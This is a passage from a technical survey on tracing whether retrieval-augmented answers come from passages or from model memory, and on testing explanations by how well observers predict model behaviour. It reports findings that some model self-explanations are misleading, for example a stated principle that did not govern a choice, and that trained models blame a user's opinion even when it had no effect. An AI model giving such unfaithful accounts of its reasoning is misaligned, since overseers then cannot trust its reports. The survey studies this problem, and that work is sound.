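The change in the number's log-probability works nearly as well and is easier to calculate by hand. For the bridge, the change is log 0.92 − log 0.30 = 1.12. If the model had given the year a probability of 0.85 without the passages, the change would be only 0.08.

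With the passages present, the probability of "1932" is 0.92 in both versions of the bridge example, so this measurement alone can't distinguish a model that already knew the year from one that didn't. Averaging over a whole sentence also weakens the signal, because most of the words have nothing to do with the disputed number.

In practice, an operator wouldn't know which number to suspect. When the researchers scored every number in an answer by Qwen2.5-7B and used the score of the most suspicious one, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

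### Why removal and entailment do badly

Leave-one-out had a mean AUROC of only 0.61. ContextCite, which Abbas and colleagues ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, reached 0.507, indistinguishable from chance.

Removing a passage doesn't suggest a different answer, so the model can still get the same year from another passage or from memory. Passage A's leave-one-out score is low because passage B also gives the year, but it would be about as low if the model had remembered the year. Value substitution puts a different year in all the passages that state it, so the model has to choose between that year and the one it remembers, if any.

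Abbas and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer, so an entailment check will pass even though the answer didn't come from the passage. This is a good reason to expect entailment checks to miss answers from memory when the passages and memory agree, but it doesn't explain the result of one of their own tests.

That test gave the entailment model the edited version of the cited passage. The edited passage contained the claim's number for 96.5% of contextual claims and none of the 35 parametric claims, so a program that searched for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment model instead gave parametric claims higher scores on average (0.33, compared with 0.21 for contextual claims). Its result is therefore partly due to its poor ability to check numbers. Three other entailment models also failed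 to give useful results.

### Knowing a fact and using it

Even the best score mainly measures what the model knew. Of the 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could have made without passages, 13.2% were parametric, compared with 2.9% of the 205 that it could not have made. A claim is therefore more likely to be parametric if the model had the knowledge to make it, so a score that detects knowledge will identify parametric claims better than chance.

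But most of the claims that the model knew were still contextual. When Abbas and colleagues looked only at the known claims, the AUROC of the entropy score fell from 0.78 to 0.65. For the claims that the model didn't know, it was 0.81, although only six of those were parametric.

The distinction matters most when a model knows a fact and also retrieves a passage containing it, which must be common for well-known facts. The score can show that the model could have answered "1932" from memory, but not that it did so when it had the passages.

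### When a warning is worth showing

An operator could use such a score to flag claims that may have come from memory. Whether this helps depends on its precision (the share of flagged claims that really are parametric) and on the relative cost of mistakes. Suppose a false warning costs 1 and missing a parametric claim costs c. If the operator flags a fraction b of all claims with precision p, the warnings avoid a cost of c × p × b and add a cost of (1 − p) × b. The net gain per claim is

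gain = b × [p(1 + c) − 1]

This is positive only if

p > 1 / (1 + c)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, c = 1 and more than half of the warnings must be right. If a missed claim is three times as bad, c = 3 and more than a quarter must be right.

The highest precision Abbas and colleagues observed was 0.45, for Qwen2.5-14B. At that precision, 45 of every 100 warnings would be correct and 55 would be false. The net result is a loss of 10 (45 − 55) if c = 1 and a gain of 80 (3 × 45 − 55) if c = 3.

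Whether the detector is accurate enough to act on depends partly on how serious a missed claim is compared with a false warning. Abbas and colleagues conclude that it isn't accurate enough, which is true if the two errors count equally, because flagging then made matters worse for all six models. But many operators would reasonably treat a missed claim as more serious, since a false warning only leads the reader to check a sound citation. When a missed claim counted three times as much as a false warning, flagging reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, 7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3% for Llama-3.1-8B. It gave no benefit for the other three.

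These results are also optimistic, because the detector knew which number to check.

### Putting the knowledge into the model

Another way to study where a statement came from is to control what the model has learned. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then gave them multiple-choice questions with six passages each, three from the training texts and three from held-out texts. When the models answered without passages, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B, so these two models had learned from the texts.

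The researchers compared ContextCite, TracLLM, AttriBoT and TokenShapley, which calculates Shapley values from the model's internal vectors. After fine-tuning, all four ranked the passages differently, and the scores of the first three generally fell. Scores can fall because training makes the answer more likely without the passages. In the bridge example, if training raised that probability for "1932" from 0.30 to 0.85 and left the other values unchanged, passage A's Shapley value would fall from 0.31 to 0.035.

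Trinh and colleagues regard the lower score as a failure, because the passage supports the answer just as well as before. They are right if users read the score as a measure of support, but the lower score is correct as a measure of what the passage adds for this particular model.

They also tested whether the scores could identify which passages came from the training texts. For two of the methods, they labelled a passage as new if it received at least an equal share of the total score (one-sixth here) and as already learned if it received less. The other two methods used a similar rule that also depended on how well the model answered without passages. Half of the passages belonged to each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the best result was 52%.

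This doesn't directly test whether a method can find the source of an answer, because a model trained on a passage may still take its answer from the prompt. The rule also labels an irrelevant new passage as already learned because its score is low.

Trinh and colleagues also don't report how many questions the 52% is based on. The dataset has 1,987, but the score uses only those that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without passages and the original model did not. If they measured the accuracies above on the whole dataset, more than 680 questions would qualify for Llama 3 8B.

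Some of their other scores seem to depend on very few answers. One of these is

utility = (correct with top passages − correct with none) / (correct with all − correct with none)

For Llama 3 8B, every utility score for three of the four methods is a multiple of 1/8, and so are the corresponding scores for removing the top passages. This suggests that the full set of passages added only eight correct answers. The same scores for Qwen3-8B all fit multiples of 1/43. Either the researchers tested few questions or the passages hardly helped. One more or one fewer correct answer would change a Llama 3 8B score by 0.125, so small differences between methods mean little for that model.

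The near-chance result is more robust. Even with only 50 questions, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, and a method that was right 58% of the time would still be of little use.

### Detectors that read the model's internals

Abbas and colleagues used only the model's output probabilities. Several other detectors look for signs of memory in its internal activity.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, calculate two scores for each token of an answer. The external context score starts with the 10% of passage tokens that an attention head attends to most. It averages their final-layer vectors and compares the result with the vector of the answer token:

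context score = cos(e, x)

Here e is the average vector of the passage tokens, x is the vector of the answer token, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. The heads whose scores were most closely related to errors were often copying heads, which copy information from one token to another.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward (MLP) layer changes the model's prediction. The researchers convert the residual stream into next-token probabilities before and after the layer, then calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions:

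memory score = JSD(P_before, P_after)

Feed-forward layers are thought to store facts, so a large change at one of them suggests that the model has added something from memory. ReDeEP predicts an error when the memory score is high and the context score is low.

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) used questions about company financial reports to calculate the same two scores with Qwen3-0.6B, and trained a classifier on the scores. They did not find the link with copying heads in this model, so they used all of its heads.

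RAGLens, which Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, uses internal features instead. A sparse autoencoder resembles the transcoders in attribution graphs, but it learns to reproduce the vector it receives. RAGLens takes each feature's highest activation on any token of the answer, keeps the features that are most informative about errors, and adds up their effects:

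log-odds of an error = β₀ + Σ_j f_j(z_j)

where z_j is the highest activation of feature j and f_j is a curve learned from labelled answers. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B tended to be active on unsupported numbers and times, such as an age that appeared nowhere in the passages. Because the effects simply add up, a user can see which features led to a warning and on which words they were active.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, a May 2026 paper that predates the one by Yu and colleagues and shares its main title. They run a model with and without a passage and subtract one internal vector from the other at the last token. They project the difference onto the direction in which such differences vary most, repeat this for several layers, and give the results to a classifier.

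### What the detectors learned to predict

These detectors are easy to mistake for tests of provenance, so it matters what their labels record.

| Method | Models | What the labels record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Annotators found unsupported content | AUROC 0.75–0.84 |
| InterpDetect | Qwen3-0.6B | Automatic judges found unsupported content | F1 about 75% |
| RAGLens | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Annotators found unsupported content | AUROC 0.84–0.90 |
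| Change in internal vectors, May paper | Nine models, 7B to 32B | The passage was old enough to be in the training data | AUROC 0.71–0.95 |
| Change in internal vectors, October paper | Five Pythia models, 70M to 2.8B | The passage was definitely in the training data | AUROC about 0.51 |
| Size of the change, October paper | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Which answer the model gave when the passage contradicted its memory | AUROC 0.96–0.98 |

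The first three methods have been tested only against hallucination labels, which here record whether the passages support an answer. If the model recalled "1932" from training, the label would be "no hallucination", because A and B support that year. If it misread A and wrote "1923", the label would be "hallucination", even though the error came from reading the passage. A detector could therefore match these labels perfectly without being able to tell whether an answer came from memory or from a passage.

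ReDeEP's context score has a similar limitation. When the model writes "1932" and one of its heads attends to "1932" in passage A, the two vectors may well be similar whether the model copied the year or recalled it. The memory score would also rise if a feed-forward layer strengthened a year that attention had already copied from the passage. Dassen and colleagues found that correct citations came with larger feed-forward updates, which is another reason for caution.

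Sun and colleagues intervened on the components by adding noise to the copying heads' attention or amplifying the late feed-forward layers. Both interventions made truthful answers less likely, and had a larger effect than the same interventions on other components. This shows that the components matter for correct answers, but not that the two scores measure where an answer came from. Sun and colleagues describe the scores as proxies.

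The clearest evidence comes from a test in which Tan and colleagues used the small model Qwen3-0.6B to check answers written by GPT-4.1 mini. The F1 score was 75.4%, compared with 74.7% on Qwen3-0.6B's own answers. Qwen3-0.6B's internal activity can't show where GPT-4.1 mini found its answers, so the detector must have been responding to how well the text fitted the passages.

Xiong and colleagues also applied RAGLens to answers from other models, and it was more accurate than the same models were when asked to judge the answers in writing. Such detectors can therefore be useful for checking whether the retrieved passages support an answer, which entailment models do unreliably.

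### Training exposure and the choice between sources

In their May paper, Yu and colleagues compare Wikipedia passages from before March 2017, which were probably in the models' training data, with passages from after February 2018, which probably were not. They say their method cannot establish where any individual answer came from. A model may have trained on a passage and still read it from the prompt, or it may recall the same fact from another source.

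Even the link with training is doubtful. In the May paper, the method did no better than chance on another dataset. In October, Yu and colleagues tested a related method on passages they could check against the training data, and it also scored close to chance. Their models were different and mostly much smaller, so this doesn't refute the earlier result. But the high scores in the May paper might reflect differences between older and newer articles rather than whether the model had seen them.

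The October paper also tested whether a model's internal vectors predict which source it follows when a passage contradicts its memory. The researchers selected questions that the model could answer from memory, then gave it a passage with a different answer. They measured how much its internal vectors changed between this prompt and one in which the passage agreed with its memory. On 112 questions, the size of this change predicted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choice with an AUROC of 0.96.

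ContextCite reached 0.87 on the same questions, far above the 0.507 that Abbas and colleagues found. This is probably because the passage supported only one of the two answers. Removing the passage would make that answer much less likely without weakening the remembered one.

A measurement that predicts whether a model will answer from the passage or from memory may still be useless for changing that choice. Yu and colleagues added a fixed direction, learned from other questions, to the Llama model's internal vectors, and the model switched from the remembered answer to the one in the passage in 24 of 110 conflicts. Changing only the length of the vectors by an equivalent amount switched none. The direction predicted the choice poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59 on the 112 questions.

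All of these results depend on a conflict between the passage and the model's memory. Yu and colleagues state that their experiments do not identify the source of an answer when the two agree, as they may in the bridge example.

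## Testing explanations by predicting the model's next answers

Removal scores, rationales and attribution graphs are hard to compare because they take different forms and nobody knows the true cause of an ordinary answer well enough to grade them against it. Researchers can instead test whether an explanation helps readers predict how the model will answer when the input changes. It should help if it captures why the model gave its original answer.

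This property is called simulatability, and the idea is older than today's language models. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) formalised the version for language models, counterfactual simulatability, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* They measured how accurately an observer predicted a model's answers after reading its explanation. Later studies also measured accuracy without the explanation, because an observer can often predict the answer anyway.

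### How the test works

1. The model answers a question, and the researcher obtains an explanation of that answer.
2. The researcher changes the input and records the model's new answer.
3. An observer, who may be a person or another language model, sees the original input, the original answer and the changed input, and predicts the new answer.
4. The observer makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation as well.

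The simulatability gain is the difference between the two accuracies:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without

An observer who is already right most of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 and the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means the explanation removed 30% of the observer's errors. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the explanation made the predictions worse. The normalised gain is unstable when the observer's initial accuracy is near 100%, because a few predictions can change it a lot.

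In the version of the bridge example where the model answers "1923" if both A and B are missing, removing passages changes the answer in only two cases (A and B together, with or without C). There are seven ways to remove one or more of the three passages, so an observer who always predicts no change is right about five of them.

Suppose the observer now learns that the model took the year from passage A, as the citation in "1932 [A]" suggests. The observer then expects the answer to change whenever A is missing, and is again right about five of the seven cases, so the gain is zero. Given the explanation that either A or B is enough and that C doesn't matter, the observer predicts all seven correctly, and the normalised gain is 1.

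These results depend on which changes the researcher tests. If the researcher removes only one passage at a time, the answer never changes. The explanation that names A then reduces accuracy from three out of three to two, and the correct explanation can't improve on a perfect score.

The test also measures something different from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights helped users even though they didn't reflect how the model worked. Conversely, a claim that head L15H8 contributed to a citation may be true, but few observers could use it to predict the next answer.

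### Comparing quoted sentences, single words and rationales

Of the studies in this section, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* is the closest to RAG, because every question comes with a paragraph from Wikipedia. It used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which some questions have no answer in the paragraph. Both questions in a pair are about the same paragraph, so the test changed the question rather than the text. The model answered the first question, and the observer, GPT-5-mini, predicted the model's answer to the second.

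For some of the explanations, the researchers took the sentence, word or both that MExGen scored highest and either inserted them into a fixed template or had GPT-4o-mini turn them into a fluent sentence. The others were rationales the model wrote itself, either step-by-step reasoning before the answer or a short justification after it. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

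| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word, quoted | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Top sentence and word, rewritten | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top word, quoted | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The way the researchers ran the test casts doubt on two conclusions that these figures suggest: that an operator should show users a whole sentence instead of a highlighted word, and that step-by-step reasoning is more informative than either.

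### An observer who couldn't see the passage

In the formal description of the test, the observer receives the whole original input, including the paragraph, but the prompts in the appendix contain only the two questions, the model's first answer and, in the second round, the explanation. If these prompts are complete, GPT-5-mini had to predict answers about a paragraph it hadn't been given, and any explanation that quoted the paragraph gave it some of the missing text.

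This could explain why rewriting the evidence removed most of its benefit. In one example, according to the quoted sentence, Arthur Woolf invented a way to reduce heating and cooling in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. GPT-4o-mini kept the patent, which answered the first question, but left out the invention. The invention doesn't help explain the first answer, but it would be useful if the second question were about 1804.

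It could also explain some of the success of step-by-step reasoning. In another example, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would answer "1890". After reading in the model's reasoning that the paragraph mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. An observer with the paragraph could have noticed the mismatch without any explanation.

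For Llama, quoting random sentences from the paragraph produced a gain of only 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top sentence, so the choice of sentence mattered. But SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions were written to resemble the answerable ones, and two similar questions may well depend on the same sentence. If they do, the top sentence for the first question is more likely than a random one to contain the text needed for the second.

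When the template named the top word as well as quoting the full sentence, the gain for Llama fell from 16.9 to 8.9 points. Missing text can't explain this drop, because the full sentence was still there. The drop probably has more to do with the observer, GPT-5-mini, because with DeepSeek-R1 as the observer the gain was 3.9 points whether or not the template named the top word. The quoted sentence alone therefore lost more than three quarters of its benefit when the observer changed, while step-by-step reasoning still gave a gain of 17.9 points.

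In a separate experiment, the researchers trained 3-billion-parameter student models to imitate each of the three models. Some students learned only from the answers, and others also learned from the explanations. At test time, all saw the paragraph but no explanation. Adding quoted sentences to the training data changed the students' accuracy by −1.0, 0.0 and 0.2 points for Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Adding step-by-step reasoning raised it by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. Learning from many explanations is different from reading one, but the result fits the idea that the quoted sentences had helped mainly by supplying text.

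### Information about the task and about the model

An explanation can help an observer by providing information about the task, such as what the passage contains, or about the model, such as a tendency to decline to answer when a name doesn't match exactly. To separate the two, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and had it predict another model's answers.

| Model to predict | Gain from its own reasoning | Gain from the other two models' reasoning |
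|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0 | 19.0 and 22.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4 | 16.3 and 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 20.1 and 21.8 |

The average gain was 21.5 points with the model's own reasoning and 19.6 with another model's, so reasoning from a model that had not produced the answer gave about nine tenths of the benefit. Some of this shared benefit may come from habits that all three models have in common, but most of it probably comes from information about the paragraph. Only about two points were specific to the model being explained.

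A better test for RAG would give the observer all the passages in both rounds and then edit them. Suppose the researcher changes the year in passage A to 1958 and leaves passage B unchanged. The observer can't tell from the passages which year the model will choose, so an explanation helps only if it contains information about the model.

### Self-explanations of decisions about people

Mayne and colleagues put all the relevant facts in the question, so their observers weren't missing any text. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions and asked models to make a binary decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. For each record, the changed input was another record that differed in at most two features. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs and averaged the results over five observer models.

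Using real records avoids implausible combinations of features. Keeping the two records similar also matters, as an example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues shows. In the example, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea compares their weights. That explanation isn't enough to predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because it doesn't include the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

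The table shows six of the models. Unlike most of the evidence in this report, these results include large commercial systems.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
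| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

All 18 models had a positive normalised gain, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Gemma 3 4B had the highest, so a larger model doesn't necessarily give more useful explanations, although the smallest models did worst.

No observer could reach a normalised gain of 100%, because the models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who always knew the most likely answer would reach 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall.

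An earlier study led by Mayne found that models could rarely identify the smallest change that would alter their prediction. The two results are compatible, because a model can correctly explain that a patient's age mattered even if it cannot state the age at which its prediction would change.

The normalised gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the observers less accurate, with a normalised gain of −30.4%.

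In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict the model's answer incorrectly after reading it. About 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The definition includes cases where all five would have been wrong without the explanation too, because the answer was hard to predict. The share of explanations that caused the error must be lower.

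### Where the gain comes from

Without an explanation, the observers expected too many changes in the models' answers. When an answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B, as an observer, wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time. Explanations reduced this to 20.4%. A much simpler hint might have produced some of that improvement, such as telling the observer that the model rarely changes its answer when only one or two details change.

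Stronger observers made this mistake less often and gained less. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose by 4.8 points from 79.4%, while Qwen3-32B's rose by 11.9 points from 65.0%. The normalised gains still differ, at about 23% and 34%. A normalised gain therefore depends on the observer as well as the explanation, and is only comparable across studies that use similar observers.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have special knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude gave a combination of reasons, including low pay and a junior position. When the researchers changed the record to show more education and a longer time at the company, the two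 models disagreed. All five observers predicted a model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

Across the five model families, the normalised gain was 30.2% to 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 28.0% to 33.2% with those from other families. The advantage was 1.7 to 4.3 points and was statistically significant in every family. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to information about themselves.

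The advantage is real but small, and about nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from another source, as in the SQuAD test. The advantage also doesn't require a model to observe its own reasoning. A model that has learned to treat short employment as an important warning sign will probably use that belief both to make predictions and to explain them.

### Tools that read activations

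The same kind of test can measure whether internal analysis helps an observer. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that searches a model's responses, mostly to real user prompts, for unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then edits the prompt and generates new responses to find out what caused the behaviour.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B generated explanations of a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

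Each test item was a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To leave a clear margin, Karvonen and colleagues used only true claims for which the change was at least 50 points and false ones for which it was at most 15. An observer model read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

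- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the features active at a token, with a label for each.

The table shows the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

| Observer | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
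|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any observer, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, and changing the number of tool calls or tokens examined made no difference.

The tools' outputs usually described both the part of the prompt the agent had edited and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. In the descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder, a judge model found an explicit causal statement for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared more often for true claims than for false ones (47% compared with 30%). However, adding them to a prediction based on the conversation raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the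 conversation.

In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the observer about where a name came from. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied this name from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt, and changing the default stopped the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations at "xqc" were about famous streamers, which made the name look as if Gemma had recalled it from memory. After reading them, the observer lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32.

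### What the negative result covers

Karvonen and colleagues let the observer read activations but not change them. They excluded activation patching and steering (adding a direction to the model's internal vectors) because either would come close to running the experiment whose result the observer had to predict. For the same reason, they didn't let the observer edit the prompt. This restriction would also rule out leave-one-out and other removal scores.

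The result is therefore not evidence against patching, and Karvonen and colleagues did not test attribution graphs. It does suggest that a description of what is active inside a model is a poor guide to what caused its behaviour. Tools that produce such descriptions had helped in earlier studies where researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. There, an investigator could look for a concept that was active in the model but absent from the prompt. In the cases CHIVE found, the cause was usually in the prompt itself, and the investigator had to work out which part mattered.

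Karvonen and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own behaviour, but neither model's explanations improved any of the five observers' predictions. This appears to contradict Mayne and colleagues' results. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference, since one study used structured decisions and the other used odd behaviour in open-ended conversations.

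That seems plausible. A model that predicts heart disease can name the symptoms that usually matter, but one that misreads a function because of its parameter names probably can't identify the names as the cause, because noticing the problem would have helped it avoid the error.

Neither study used retrieval, and RAG answers could resemble either kind of task. Choosing between two dates in conflicting passages resembles a structured decision. Citing the designer's passage only because it contains "1932" is more like the errors CHIVE finds, and the model's own explanation of such a citation may be of little use.

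### Observers who don't need the explanation

An observer may also predict a model's answer by solving the task themselves. Anyone who reads passages A and B will expect the answer "1932", whatever the explanation contains. Measuring the observer's accuracy without the explanation shows how often this happens, but the observer may still ignore the explanation when it is provided in the second round.

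In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with text classifiers for tasks such as sorting biographies by occupation, film reviews by sentiment and news by topic. The observers were language models with up to 15 billion parameters. In most conditions, they saw examples of a classifier's predictions, sometimes with explanations, and then predicted its output for new texts.

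The researchers chose the new texts so that the classifier was right about half of them and wrong about the rest. An observer who always gave the true label would therefore score 0.5. Observers who saw only the task description and class names scored more than 0.7 on several datasets. Even if they matched every correct prediction, they must have matched more than 40% of the classifier's errors (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Ambiguous texts probably misled the observers and the classifier in the same way.

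Explanations usually raised these scores only slightly, and their content seemed to matter little. In a test with the classes "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon", one method explained "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another presented "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explicitly instructing the observers to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

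A possible remedy is to hide the names of the classes, so that the observer has to learn what "Class 0" means. But Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing the hidden name. They invented one that only named the predicted class, for example by associating Class 0 with "surgeon". It scored higher than every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier works. Removing the exact names from explanations wouldn't solve this, since synonyms would reveal them too.

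The quoted sentences in the SQuAD test may have worked similarly, by giving the observer what it needed to solve the task. Poché and colleagues recommend using an uninformative explanation of this kind as a baseline, testing with several observers, and choosing difficult tasks or cases where the model makes errors.

In the bridge example, this would mean testing inputs for which a sensible reader would predict the wrong answer. If both passages give the year as 1790 and the model still answers "1932", the observer can predict that answer only by knowing that the model rejects implausible dates. Poché and colleagues used fairly small observers that did not reason before answering, so larger ones may make better use of explanations.

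### When the observers are people

All the observers so far were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also recruited 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The researchers varied each of 50 questions in seven ways, for example by replacing a word with a near-synonym or adding a relevant fact.

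The participants' accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them. The figures for each type of question suggest 700 predictions in each condition, so the improvement amounts to about 14 more correct predictions. If the predictions were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Their average confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale when they had explanations.

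Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a convincing detail that turned out not to matter. Citations in a RAG system might similarly make readers more confident without helping them predict when the system will be wrong.

The language models that Hong and Roth used as observers gained much more, with accuracy rising by an average of about 31 percentage points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger one. Part of this gain may be due to the scoring. Without explanations, the weaker model answered only 40.5% of one type of question correctly, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. It had probably declined to guess in many cases, which counted as errors, whereas the human participants always had to choose.

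On the questions that people also answered, their predictions matched a language model's only about 60% of the time, and random guesses would match about half the time. An explanation that helps an automated observer make better predictions is therefore only weak evidence that the same explanation would help a person.

### Training models to give more useful explanations

Researchers can also use simulation as a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models with up to 235 billion parameters to write reasoning that helps an observer. For planted hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, the method works roughly as follows:

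1. The model answers a question with the hint in the prompt, and again without it.
2. An observer reads the reasoning from the first answer and predicts the second.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state how the hint affected it, with up to ten attempts.
4. Training makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and the rejected reasoning less likely.

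The aim is to make the hint's role clearer in the model's reasoning, not to stop the model from using the hint, so a trained model may still defer to the professor.

Hase and Potts also wanted to avoid rewarding a model for blaming every answer on a hint. They therefore used a score that combines two rates:

score = √(recall × specificity)

Here recall is the share of hint-changed answers that the observer identifies as changed, and specificity is the share of unaffected answers that it identifies as unaffected. Training raised this score by about 35 points, but the improvement did not carry over to hints against an answer instead of for one.

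The researchers also trained models on more general changes, such as asking about a different object or replacing "most" with "least". They kept only the questions on which the model and the observer disagreed about the right answer, so that the observer couldn't succeed by solving the task, the problem Poché and colleagues identified. On these questions, training improved the observer's accuracy by only 2 points. Reasoning that reveals a planted hint therefore may not help an observer much with other changes.

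Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a wider range of cases, using thousands of CHIVE's experiments. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B learned to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, and came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8. Their predictions also improved on planted hints, which were not part of the training. But Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of the privileged access that Mayne and colleagues reported, although they tested trained predictions rather than written explanations.

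Training the models to write explanations was less successful. The new explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, so they helped weak observers but misled strong ones. In a test where users gave their own opinion on a moral question, the trained Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer and in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made little difference.

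## Diagnosing a wrong answer from retrieval to citation

An operator explaining one wrong answer can rule out many causes without any attribution method. The table lists the checks, starting with those that take the least work.

| Question | Check | Access needed | Go on to the next check if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the retriever find the passage? | Look for it in the list of candidates | Document collection and retrieval log | It is in the list |
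| Did it reach the model intact? | Compare the final prompt with the source | Final prompt | The prompt contains the fact |
| Did it affect the answer? | Supply, remove and edit the passage | Control of the prompt, text output | The model has the fact and still answers wrongly |
| Was the citation earned? | Read the cited source, then change it | Source text, control of the prompt | The same fault recurs on other questions |
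| Which components are responsible? | Activation patching or an attribution graph | Model weights | |

It makes sense to rerun the unchanged prompt several times before starting the checks. If only one run in 20 gives the wrong year, random sampling is a more likely cause than a missing passage. The checks assume that the operator knows the right answer, or at least which document contains it.

### Why the retriever missed a passage

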